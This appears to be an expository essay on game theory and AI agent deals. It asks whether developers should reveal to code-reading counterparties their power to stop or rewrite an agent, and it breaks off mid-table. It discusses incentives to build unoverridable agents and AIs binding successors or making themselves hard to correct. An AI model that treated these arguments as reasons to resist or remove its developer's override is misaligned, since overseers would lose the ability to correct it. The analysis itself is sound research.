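# Disclosing developer overrides to counterparties that can inspect an AI agent's code

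## What a developer override is and how agents read each other's code

A developer override is a developer's power to stop an AI agent, replace its action or rewrite its program. The developer here is the person or organisation that holds this power, whether it built the agent or only runs it. Developers keep overrides for safety and for ordinary commercial control. Overrides start to matter to outsiders when agents make deals with one another, especially under mutual code inspection, where each side reads the other's program before either acts.

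In a hypothetical case, two manufacturers, Alder and Birch, each run a purchasing agent. Alder holds a reserved batch of chips that Birch urgently needs, and Birch holds a batch of sensors that Alder needs just as urgently. Each firm can resell its own batch for 10,000 euros, but that batch is worth 30,000 euros to the other firm. The agents decide once, at the same moment, whether to release their batches or keep them. Before the decision, the firms exchange code. Birch's engineers see that Alder's program runs a test on Birch's program and releases the chips if Birch passes. Below the test, they find a line that makes the program discard the result and follow orders if a signed message arrives from Alder's head of purchasing.

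No published theorem appears to settle whether Alder gained or lost by leaving that line in view. Birch might treat the line as a weakness to exploit, or as a known factor that its own program can allow for. It might also ignore the line because it always had to trust Alder anyway. The nearest results come from program games, the economics of delegation and research on corrigibility. Applying them here takes care, because the standard program game has no override and most work on corrigibility has no counterparty (the other agent, together with whoever controls it).

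A firm can run into Alder's problem by following two recommendations in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that deal across organisational boundaries. The first is to require explicit approval by the agent's principal before any irreversible or high-value transaction. The second is to use commitment devices, such as smart contracts, with which agents can make enforceable promises.

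### Kinds of override, and why developers want them

Overrides come in three kinds. A veto blocks an action, a substitution replaces it with another, and a rewrite changes the program itself. In the chip deal, doing nothing means keeping the batch, so a veto can turn a release into a refusal but not the reverse. A substitution, such as Alder's extra line, can change either decision to the other. A rewrite could delete the test for this deal and every later one.

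Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, gave substitution a formal shape. Their scheme consists of a function I, which looks at the history h so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether to interrupt, a cap θ on the probability of interruption, and a replacement policy π_INT that takes over during the interruption. If π is the agent's ordinary policy, the agent picks action a with probability

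θ·I(h)·π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a|h).

Suppose θ·I(h) is 0.1, the ordinary policy always releases and the replacement always keeps. The agent then releases nine times in ten. Orseau and Armstrong insist that I and θ belong to the agent and not to its environment. Both quantities describe how the agent responds once somebody has pressed the button. A counterparty that reads the code can therefore learn the response, but not how often anybody will press the button, which depends on the developer's intentions or company rules.

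Developers want override powers because they expect to make mistakes. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued that programmers are unlikely to specify complex goals correctly at the first attempt, and that an agent with the wrong goal has, by default, a reason to resist correction, because it will usually achieve more of that goal if left unchanged. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction. Such an agent must accept attempts to alter it or turn it off, refrain from manipulating or deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures (or at least report them), and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new agents it creates. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe models to harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of wisdom in applying good values. Such faults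 can come to light after deployment, when an override may be the quickest remedy.

Getting an agent to leave its override alone is harder than installing one. Soares and colleagues showed this with a shutdown button. An agent will give up something to prevent the button from being pressed if its payoff after shutdown is too low, or to get it pressed if that payoff is too high. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) narrows the goal to agents that respect shutdown requests in specified circumstances, which makes the scope of the override part of the problem's definition. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that an agent can meet the criteria for corrigibility within a formal model if its safety terms strictly outrank its task reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem.

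The corrigibility requirement that constrains an agent's dealings with outsiders is the requirement to preserve its programmers' control. A corrigible agent cannot give up its developer's override to get a better deal, however good. Only the developer can narrow the override.

### The program game

The theory of agents that read each other's code starts from the program game, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other's text as input and outputs an action, and the players receive the payoffs for that pair of actions. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes this as two stacked games, with the agents playing the lower one and their designers the upper one. In the chip deal, Alder and Birch are the designers.

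The lower game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperate" means releasing the batch and "defect" means keeping it. Payoffs are in units of 10,000 euros, with Alder's listed first in each cell.

| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The usual letters for these payoffs are T = 4 (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R = 3 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 1 (mutual defection) and S = 0 (the sucker's payoff). In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the game theorist Oesterheld describes the same dilemma as a choice between raising one's own payoff by one and raising the other player's by three. Without readable code, Alder does better by defecting whatever Birch does, getting 4 instead of 3 if Birch cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Birch defects. The same reasoning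 applies to Birch, so both firms defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose the programs can read each other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Alder submits this program and Birch submits an exact copy, both programs cooperate and Birch gets 3. If Birch submits anything else, Alder's program defects and Birch gets at most 1. Birch therefore does best with the copy, and by symmetry so does Alder. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player gains by switching to another program. Howard and McAfee had each described a program of this type in the 1980s. Readable code makes cooperation an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, as Duclaux,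 Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

Copy-matching is brittle. An added comment breaks it, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes, and so does an extra space. Two firms that write their programs independently will almost never produce the same text, and two copy-matching programs with trivial differences always defect on each other.

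Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, removed the need for the two programs to have identical text. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic: if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself.

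Let A be the statement that Alder's FairBot cooperates and B the statement that Birch's does. If A is provable, then B is true, because Birch's program would find the proof and cooperate. Likewise, if B is provable, then A is true. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true. This implication has the form Löb's theorem requires, so "A and B" is provable, both programs find their proofs, and both cooperate. The programs can differ in spacing or programming language, because the proof concerns what they do.

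If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot is also unexploitable, which Barasz and colleagues define as never cooperating with a program that defects against it. An opponent can therefore earn at most 3 from it, not 4, so two FairBots are in equilibrium. Real programs cannot search for ever, but Critch and colleagues use a version that checks only proofs up to a fixed length, and the result still holds if that limit is large enough.

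FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, which Barasz and colleagues considered a waste. They preferred PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots but defects against unconditional cooperators. A visible commitment to cooperate therefore earns cooperation from a program like PrudentBot only if the commitment is conditional.

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, as game theorists call results of this kind, that extends conditional programs beyond this one game. It shows that programs can sustain in equilibrium any outcome that gives each player more than its punishment payoff, which is the most a player can secure when the others do their best to hold its payoff down. In the chip deal this is 1, since a firm whose counterparty keeps its batch can still keep its own. The construction is a longer version of copy-matching. Every program contains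 the agreed action for its owner and a punishment for any player whose text departs from the agreed one. Readable programs let players reach such outcomes in a single meeting. Economists had long known that patient players can reach them by meeting repeatedly, and *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) starts from that result before turning to games that people play only once.

The theorem allows a wide range of outcomes, including unfair ones. In Oesterheld's example, one program always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.4. Both exceed the punishment payoff of 1, so this arrangement is as stable as the fair one. The theorem excludes only outcomes that leave a player below the punishment payoff, such as one firm always releasing while the other always keeps.

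### Where the override enters

All of this assumes that the program the counterparty reads is the program that acts. An override makes that assumption false, and where it fails depends on the kind of override.

Copy-matching can fail even when Alder and Birch submit the same text, including the override line. The texts match, so both programs choose to release. Then Alder's agent receives a signed message and keeps the chips, while Birch's agent receives no message and Birch is left with 0. The same program can act differently when its inputs differ, and the override is an input that nobody can read in advance.

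The outcome is different for a proof-based program. With the override line in place, some messages can stop Alder's program from releasing the batch. A sound system cannot prove a false statement, so a Birch program that requires proof that Alder's program releases whatever message arrives will defect. Alder's test on Birch will then fail, and the firms will fall back to 1 each. Birch could instead require proof only that Alder's program releases if no message comes, but it would then bear the risk that one does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, favour programs that run the opponent instead of proving things about it, partly because it may be impossible to prove anything about a large neural network. A simulated run has the same limitation, since it shows what Alder's agent does when the head of purchasing sends no message.

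If Alder can swap the program after Birch has read it, the text Birch read won't reveal the change, and Birch's proof may be correct but concern a program that no longer runs. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists modification after inspection as a standing difficulty of the program-equilibrium approach. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a partial remedy, in which two parties sign a contract and the hired agent runs inside an open-source enclosure. Both parties verify the enclosure's running build by remote attestation, in which hardware certifies which software is running. In the paper's example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent, and the enclosure holds a 300-euro fee. It releases the fee on proof that the trip is booked and the visa granted, without further approval from the family.

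This kind of attestation would let Birch verify that Alder had not swapped the program, but it would not protect Birch from the override line, because the unaltered program still obeys the head of purchasing.

### What there is to disclose

"Disclosing the override" can mean several things, and confusing them leads to mistaken arguments about disclosure. Alder may disclose that an override exists. It may disclose the override's scope, which covers who can use it, when, on what grounds, and what it can change. Or it may disclose its policy, meaning how it intends to use the override within that scope.

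If Birch learns only that an override exists, it knows that the program's decision may not be final but has to guess the rest. Knowing the override's scope is much more useful. Birch can estimate the risk if the code lets one named officer block a shipment before midnight for breaching export rules, but it can rely on almost none of the program's commitment if the code accepts any order from anyone with a password. The code can, at least in principle, show both the existence and the scope of an override, subject to the limits of inspection (Nayebi proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrarily modified agent will ever violate corrigibility).

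A policy statement such as "We use this only for legal compliance" is a promise about what people will do, so Birch can't verify it by reading Alder's code. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies contracts offered by a party that can renege, and starts from the observation that such a promise "is not automatically credible", because the maker honours it only as long as reneging is less attractive. If Alder wants the policy to rest on more than Birch's goodwill, it has to build the policy into the override's scope, for instance by having the program reject any message that lacks a compliance officer's signature.

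### Promises and threats

A promise is a commitment to act in the other side's favour, and a threat is a commitment to harm it unless it complies. Conditional programs usually contain both. In the copy-matching program, the promise is to release the batch to a matching program, and the threat is to keep it from any other. An override can weaken either commitment, and the results are quite different.

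In the chip deal, the override undermines Alder's promise to release the batch, which is the commitment that makes both firms better off. Once Alder has read Birch's code and knows that Birch will release, it can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by ordering its own agent to keep. Alder has no reason to override its threat, because it would want to keep the batch anyway against a firm that defects.

A second example shows the opposite effect. Suppose Alder's program is written to cancel a shared delivery contract, at a cost of 2 to each firm, unless Birch makes a side payment of 1. If nobody can change the program, Birch pays, because losing 1 is better than losing 2. If Alder has a visible override, Birch can reason that Alder would respond to a refusal by stepping in rather than lose 2 for nothing. Birch then refuses, and the contract survives if Birch has judged Alder correctly. Alder has lost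 a means of extortion, which is bad for Alder, good for Birch, and arguably good for anyone who has to live among such agents. Whether weakening commitment counts against overrides therefore depends on which commitment the deal relied on.

There are three competing views of disclosure. The first is that revealing an override invites exploitation, because a committed counterparty (one whose program nobody on its side can still change) can press its demands on a developer it can see is free to give way. The second is that disclosure makes conditional cooperation possible, because a program can set conditions on an override it can read, whereas it can only defend itself against one it suspects. The third is that disclosure changes little, because the outcome depends on whether the counterparty believes the developer, and code cannot make it do so.

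## The case that disclosure invites exploitation

The argument that disclosure invites exploitation concerns disputes in which each side can either yield or hold firm. It has four premises:

1. The counterparty is committed. Once its program holds firm, nobody on its side can change it.
2. The developer would rather yield than see both agents hold firm.
3. The developer can still use the override after the counterparty has locked itself in.
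4. The counterparty knows all this when it chooses its program.

Given these premises, the counterparty should hold firm. Even if the agent's own program also holds firm, the developer will foresee the clash and order the agent to yield, because yielding is the smaller loss. Disclosure matters because the counterparty can count on this only if it knows about the override.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this kind of behaviour policy exploitation, in which one agent finds a flaw in another and builds a strategy around it. According to the framework, stronger agents are the most likely to do this because they are better at spotting flaws. If a developer publishes its override, weaker agents don't have to find the flaw themselves.

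### Schelling on the strength of having no discretion

The idea comes from economics. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) looked at deals in which both sides would accept any price within a range rather than walk away. He argued that the advantage often goes to the side that has visibly given up its power to accept less, and that a side that keeps its freedom of choice may be keeping only the "freedom to capitulate".

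Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer sends an agent who can pay at most $16,000, and the directors who set that limit cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this too, the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The agent gets the lower price because it cannot agree to a higher one. If the agent could phone the directors for approval, the seller could ask for $19,000 and tell the agent to call. An override that the counterparty knows about likewise lets it demand more than the agent can agree to alone.

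Schelling compared commitment to the legal doctrine of the last clear chance, which recognises that one party to an accident may still have been able to prevent it when the other no longer could. A driver who speeds up until stopping is impossible leaves the oncoming driver with the whole burden of avoiding a crash. A developer with a working override always keeps a last chance, so a committed counterparty can leave the burden to the developer. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled seeing the idea at work during years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

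### A worked example in Chicken

The exploitation argument applies to threats that hurt the side carrying them out. The chip deal cannot illustrate it, because Alder has no reason to call off its threat there. The standard game with such threats is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each waits for the other to swerve.

Suppose Alder and Birch share a testing line, and their agents must claim hours on it for the coming month. Each agent can yield, claiming at most half of the best hours, or hold firm, claiming nearly all of them. If both hold firm, the line stands idle. Payoffs are again in units of 10,000 euros, with Alder's first.

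| | Birch yields | Birch holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Alder holds firm** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without readable code, the game has two equilibria in which neither firm randomises. In each, one firm stands its ground and the other yields. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) notes that the player who makes a convincing commitment to stand its ground wins, and that refusing to play amounts to yielding. Duclaux and colleagues show that any equilibrium without randomising survives in the program game, where code is readable. Each firm can submit a program that ignores the other's and always takes its equilibrium action.

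Alder can aim for a better outcome with a conditional program that yields to programs that yield and holds firm against all others. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) proved a two-player version of the folk theorem for strategies that respond to the other side's action. The theorem covers the even split here because each firm can guarantee itself only 1.

Suppose first that nobody can change Alder's program and that Birch reads it before choosing its own. Birch gets 3 if it yields and 0 if it holds firm, so it yields and both get 3.

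Now suppose Alder has an override that it will use to avoid a clash. Birch submits a program that always holds firm and that nobody at Birch can recall. Alder's program also holds firm in response. Alder's head of purchasing can let the clash happen and get 0, or order the agent to yield and get 1. The head of purchasing orders it to yield, so Birch gets 4 instead of 3 and Alder gets 1 instead of 3. This was the right decision at the time, but Alder is 20,000 euros worse off because Birch could predict it.

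Birch will often be unsure whether Alder has such an override. Let p be the probability Birch assigns to Alder having one and using it to yield. Holding firm then gives Birch 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4p, while yielding gives 3. Birch therefore does better by holding firm if p is above 3/4.

If Birch's estimate of p is 1/2, holding firm is worth only 2 to it, so it yields and Alder keeps its 3. Disclosure that raises p to 1 then costs Alder 20,000 euros. If Birch's estimate was already above 3/4, disclosure costs Alder nothing, because Birch would have held firm anyway. On this model, disclosure is most damaging to developers whose counterparties would otherwise have assumed the agent had no override.

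However, p can stay below 1 even after Birch reads the code, because it also depends on whether Alder would use the override in time. If Birch puts the chance of that at 70 percent, full disclosure leaves p at 0.7, holding firm is worth 2.8, and Birch still yields. The argument has full force only if the counterparty is confident about the developer's preferences and speed as well as the code.

The 3/4 threshold also assumes that Alder can use the override only to yield. If the head of purchasing can order either action, Birch also takes a risk by yielding, because Alder could then hold firm and take 4, leaving Birch with 1. If p is now the probability that Alder has an override and will use it to take whichever action has the higher payoff, yielding is worth 3 − 2p to Birch and holding firm is still worth 4p, so the threshold falls to 1/2. An unrestricted override is therefore more dangerous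 to reveal, because it makes yielding less attractive to Birch as well as making holding firm more attractive.

In Chicken, a player either can back down or cannot. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, studied the cases in between, using a game in which two players demand shares of a pie. If the demands add up to more than the whole, each player decides whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other's demand leaves. A player that backs down incurs a penalty that grows with the size of its concession. Dutta proved that increasing a player's penalty raises both the best and the worst payoff that player can get in equilibrium. The result applies to overrides by analogy.

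In the simplest version, the cost of backing down is a number k times the share conceded. If k is 1 for both players, Dutta's formula puts each player's equilibrium share between one third and two thirds. If k drops to 0.1 for one of them, as it might for a developer that can back down by sending a single message, that player's share lies between about 5 and 52 percent. A lower k therefore reduces the player's largest possible share and reduces its smallest possible share even more, but an even split remains possible. The outcome is less bleak than in the Chicken example because neither of Dutta's players is fully committed.

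### Two AIs that each demand 60 percent

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, applied similar reasoning to AIs that can bind their successors. Suppose two AIs want the same resource. Each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60 percent of it, but the other can't verify this until some time later. During that delay, both may lock in the demand. Their demands would then total 120 percent of the resource, and neither could withdraw.

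Schelling had described the same trap in bargaining by letter. If an offer binds its sender when signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives, two letters can cross and leave both senders committed to incompatible offers.

Two AIs might avoid conflict if each committed to demanding 60 percent unless it verified that the other had made an incompatible demand. In a footnote, DiGiovanni explains why they might refuse this escape clause. Each could reason that if the other sees it will revoke its commitment when demands conflict, the other will exploit this by demanding more. Each would then prefer a commitment it cannot revoke, so the risk of conflict would remain.

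This applies the exploitation argument to an AI's own program, so the worry does not depend on having a human in charge. It still describes how AIs might reason, rather than how they have been shown to reason. An escape clause fires whenever its condition is met, so a counterparty that reads it knows what will happen, whereas a developer may or may not step in. That uncertainty can keep p below the threshold, which gives a discretionary override some protection that an automatic clause lacks.

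The example's comparison between Alder with and without an override also has a weakness, because Alder gets 3 without one only if Birch reads the program correctly and responds sensibly. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) points out that most research on program games studies equilibria rather than the failure to reach one. If each side expects the other to give way, both can be wrong. DiGiovanni's proposals include renegotiation programs, which keep each side's demand but look for a less harmful outcome if the demands conflict.

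### Pressure on the developer

An override also changes whom the counterparty has to persuade. In Schelling's example, a house buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. The bet gives the buyer a reason to refuse a higher price, but the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release him and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The seller now negotiates with the third party, so the bet helps the buyer only to the extent that the third party is harder to reach than the buyer or has less reason to give in.

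The holder of an override is in a similar position. Birch's agent cannot persuade Alder's program to concede, because the program runs its test and acts on the result. But Birch's managers can phone Alder's head of purchasing, say that the testing line will stand idle from Monday, and suggest sending the signed message. They can lock in their own program late on Friday, when the head of purchasing has little time to consult anyone. If that fails, they can approach the head of purchasing's superiors or Alder's customers.

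The person who can override the agent may also give way sooner than the firm would like. Schelling noted that employees who bargain for a firm may have more to gain from reaching an agreement than from getting good terms. In the table above, a clash costs Alder only 10,000 euros more than yielding does, but it could look much worse to a head of purchasing whose job is to keep production running.

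Pressure can also come from criminals. Schelling mentioned trucks that carried the notice "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control." The notice protects the driver because a robber who believes the notice has no reason to threaten him. By contrast, code that names the officer who can override an agent makes that officer a target for bribes and threats.

Schelling suggested making a bet harder to renegotiate by choosing third parties who are expensive to reach, spreading the bet among so many people that buying them all out costs too much, or using an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating. A developer could adopt a comparable restriction on overrides for each of these, such as requiring several officers to sign. Each restriction would also slow the developer down when an agent has gone wrong and needs to be stopped quickly.

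### Where the argument can fail

The premise that the counterparty is committed will often be false. Birch has the same reasons as Alder to keep an override, and if both firms can back down, they are playing ordinary Chicken again. That game has two lopsided equilibria and a third in which each firm randomises. If Birch holds firm with probability q, Alder expects 3 − 2q from yielding and 4 − 4q from holding firm, and these are equal when q is 1/2. By symmetry, both firms hold firm half the time. They clash in a quarter of cases and average 2 each. For Alder, this is worse than the even split but better than the 1 it gets against a committed Birch. Disclosure is therefore most harmful against counterparties that have already given up control of their own agents.

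Alder may also prefer a clash to yielding if it has a reputation to protect. If yielding would cost it more than 10,000 euros in later deals, because other firms would learn that it yields, its total payoff from yielding is below 0 and it will let the clash stand. Schelling gave the example of a motor insurance company, which can threaten to sue more effectively than a private motorist because it has to think of all the accidents still to come. A developer that runs thousands of copies of an agent is more like the insurer. Birch still has to believe that Alder cares about those later deals, though, and it can't confirm that by reading the program.

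Timing may also keep Birch from exploiting the override. The override helps Birch only if Alder can use it after Birch has locked in and before the agents act, and agents may complete a deal in seconds. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the flash crash of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to one another. It argues that competition pushes firms towards agents that act much faster than their human overseers. A developer that is too slow to intervene, or that cannot see what the counterparty has done, has no last chance to yield. An override that slow could not prevent an accident in the current deal either, but it can still be useful. If rewriting the program takes a day, Alder's position in the current deal stays intact, and Alder can still correct the program before the next deal.

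Finally, the agent may have had no threat worth protecting. In the chip deal, Alder would not call off its threat anyway, and in the delivery-contract example, the threat was costly but served only to extract a payment. The exploitation argument is strong when a threat is costly to carry out and defends a reasonable share, and the testing-line example was designed to meet both conditions.

### The incentive to build agents that nobody can override

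If the premises hold, Alder can delete the override, let Birch verify the deletion, and get its 3 back. Its competitors can do the same. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a possible arms race in commitments, in which the assistants that serve their users best are those that commit "the *fastest* and the *hardest*". The AI systems themselves may have the same incentive. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that advanced AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to interpret, so that others would believe their commitments. But a corrigible agent would leave its override in place.

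How much a developer would gain is uncertain, even in a field where theorists have long expected a large effect. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether nuclear threats are more convincing when a machine carries them out. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, President Putin controlled the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically.

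In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, respondents rated a launch about 12 percentage points more likely under the automated threat than under the ordinary one. Twenty percent of those given the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line, compared with 11 percent of those given the ordinary threat. The description of the automated system included a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from their second experiment, with about 1,060 people, because a real system might well include an override. They also dropped the matching sentence about Putin from the description of the ordinary threat. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy the two threats was no longer statistically significant.

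A third experiment used the same wording with 117 Members of Parliament. They thought a launch about equally likely in both versions, roughly 39 percent, but were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. Together, the experiments suggest that removing human control can strengthen a threat, but not reliably. None of them compared people who were told an override existed with people who were told it did not, so they can't show how much the override itself matters. The respondents were also judging a political scenario and had no code to inspect.

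The threat in these experiments came from an aggressor. More generally, an agent that nobody can override is as useful for extortion as for defending an even split. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to make credible commitments dual-use for this reason. Its example is ransomware, which becomes more effective if the attacker can commit to restoring the victim's data on payment. In the testing-line game, a firm that can bind its agent to Alder's conditional program can just as easily bind it to hold firm whatever happens. If both firms bind their agents to hold firm before seeing each other's code, both get 0.

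Even a firm that cares only about its own payoff has to allow for such accidents. In the worked example, let e be the probability that Birch holds firm regardless, because it has misread Alder's program or committed before seeing it. Without an override, Alder averages 3(1 − e). With a disclosed override that it will use, it always gets 1. Alder therefore does better without the override if e is below 2/3, which seems to favour removal in nearly every realistic case.

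That conclusion depends on a clash costing little. Suppose a clash damages the testing line and costs each firm 970,000 euros, so that each firm's payoff is −97 instead of 0. Alder's average payoff without an override becomes 3(1 − e) − 97e, and removing the override no longer benefits Alder once e exceeds 2 percent. As the damage from a clash increases, a smaller chance of error is enough to justify keeping a human who can call it off.

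The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 is a case of this kind. An early-warning system reported an American strike, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and did not pass it up the chain of command. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that passing it on could have led the Soviet leadership to order immediate retaliation. A retaliation system without human discretion would have made the Soviet threat more certain, but it would have had no officer to judge whether the alarm was false. Even Dead Hand, the Soviet system that monitored for signs of a nuclear attack and checked whether the leadership could still communicate, passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker rather than launching by itself.

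A developer that deletes the override to win one kind of negotiation also loses protection against the agent's faults in every other situation, and some of the resulting harm would fall on people who had no part in the deal. In the testing-line example, Alder can gain at most 20,000 euros by making its agent unstoppable. It can instead forgo that money and keep the ability to stop the agent.

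## The case that disclosure makes conditional cooperation possible

Once Alder discloses its override, Birch can read it as part of Alder's program and attach conditions to it. If Birch only suspects an override, it can't set such conditions and must either trust Alder or refuse the deal.

The exploitation argument depends on the developer being able to use the override as it pleases. The case for disclosure is that a developer can also show a counterparty a limited override, which the counterparty may be willing to accept.

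### How much override a counterparty can accept

In the chip deal, suppose Alder's program releases the chips to any program that passes its test, but with probability q Alder's override turns that release into a refusal. Suppose also that both firms know q and, for now, that Birch has no override.

If Birch submits a program that passes the test and releases the sensors, it gets 3 when the override stays unused and 0 when Alder uses it, for an average of 3 − 3q. If Birch submits a program that defects, Alder's test fails, both firms keep their batches and Birch gets 1. Birch therefore has reason to cooperate as long as 3 − 3q is at least 1, which means q can be as high as 2/3. With the usual letters for the payoffs, the condition is

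q ≤ (R − P)/(R − S).

The limit depends on how much the exchange is worth. If each firm could resell its own batch for 25,000 euros instead of 10,000, P would rise to 2.5 while R and S stayed at 3 and 0. Birch could then accept an override probability of at most 1/6, because it would gain less from the exchange while risking the same number of sensors.

Alder's average payoff is 3(1 − q) + 4q, or 3 + q, so it rises as Alder uses the override more. Each use gains Alder 10,000 euros and costs Birch 30,000. At q = 2/3, Birch averages exactly 1, which is no more than it would get without cooperating. Birch therefore has reason to set a limit below 2/3. If its program releases the sensors only when q is at most 0.1, Alder can accept and average 3.1, or refuse and get 1. Alder would accept even a limit of zero, since it would still get 3.

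Every limit from 0 to 2/3 can hold in equilibrium, so the firms still have to bargain over which one to adopt. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld raised a version of this problem and left open whether a program should always defect against one that cooperates 95 percent of the time. In the chip deal, if Birch's program refuses because of a 5 percent override, it gives up 1.85 to avoid an average loss of 0.15. But if Alder expects Birch to tolerate 5 percent, Alder may ask for 10 percent.

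Matching overrides make the bargaining easier. Let r be the probability that Birch's own override turns its release into a refusal. Birch's average becomes 3 − 3q + r, and Alder's becomes 3 − 3r + q. If q and r are equal, each firm averages 3 − 2q, which is better than 1 for any q below 1. For example, if both firms override half their releases, each still averages 2. Both firms can therefore accept the condition "Your override may be no wider than mine", but neither can write it without seeing the other's override.

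Disclosure also helps Birch tell careful developers from reckless ones. Suppose Birch suspects an override and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Alder uses it in one deal out of ten, and a 70 percent chance that Alder uses it every time. The average q is 0.73, so Birch refuses, and a careful Alder gets 1 instead of 3.1. If the code shows how often Alder uses the override, Birch deals with a careful Alder and refuses a reckless one.

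At even odds, the average q is 0.55, and Birch cooperates without disclosure and averages 1.35. Disclosure raises this to 1.85 because Birch can avoid the reckless developer. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), DiGiovanni and Clifton showed that agents with private information can sustain efficient outcomes if they can make their disclosures conditional. Alder might similarly show its override only to a program that shows its own.

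### The limit has to bind the developer

These calculations treat q as fixed, but q depends on what people at Alder do. If the code lets the head of purchasing stop any release, a self-interested Alder can choose q after Birch has submitted its program. Since 3 + q is highest at q = 1, Alder will stop every release. Birch can work this out, so it expects 0 from cooperating and defects. Alder's test then fails and both firms get 1.

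Birch cannot verify a promise to use the override only once in ten deals, so the override must be limited so that q stays below the threshold whatever Alder later wants. The program might ignore all but a set share of override messages or require an outsider's signature, though either limit could hinder a needed override in an emergency.

Auctions have a similar problem. *Conditional Recall* cites work by Akbarpour and Li on auctioneers who can profit from what bidders reveal to them. When auctioneers can do this, many standard auction designs become unworkable unless something binds the auctioneer as well. Alder is in the auctioneer's position if it can read Birch's program and then decide whether to honour its own.

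A loose limit may still be enough for small deals. In Li's model of contracts, the party offering the contract always wants more effort from the other side, but becomes more tempted to renege as that effort increases. It can therefore obtain effort only up to the point where it would rather renege. By analogy, suppose that stopping a promised release costs Alder 6,000 euros in legal fees whatever the size of the deal. Alder would override the chip deal, because doing so would bring it an extra 10,000 euros, but it would honour a deal half that size.

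Even a binding limit is not enough to produce cooperation, because Birch would keep its sensors if Alder released the chips unconditionally. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), no one-sided, unconditional commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but commitments that depend on each other can. So Alder's program has to test Birch's, and Birch's has to test the limit on Alder's override. The paper also warns that conditional schemes require agents to reveal their commitments or source code, which may be impractical, and that the two sides may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. Alder and Birch would at least need to agree on a way to express limits that both programs can check.

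### When an approval requirement reassures the other side

Disclosure is most useful when the other side would cooperate if it felt safe. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives an example. It extends a model Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017.

In the original off-switch game, a single agent can act, wait for a human's approval or shut itself off. It doesn't know whether the human would want the action. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and shutting off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 2 on average if the human blocks the action only when it would do harm. An agent that is unsure whether the action is good and trusts the human's judgement therefore has a reason to wait.

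Agrawal and colleagues imagined two nations whose AI systems watch for cyberthreats. Both systems detect signs that a flaw in the world's submarine cable network threatens critical infrastructure. Each can respond at once, wait for its government's approval or shut off. The first agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent shuts off |
|---|---|---|---|
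| **First agent acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
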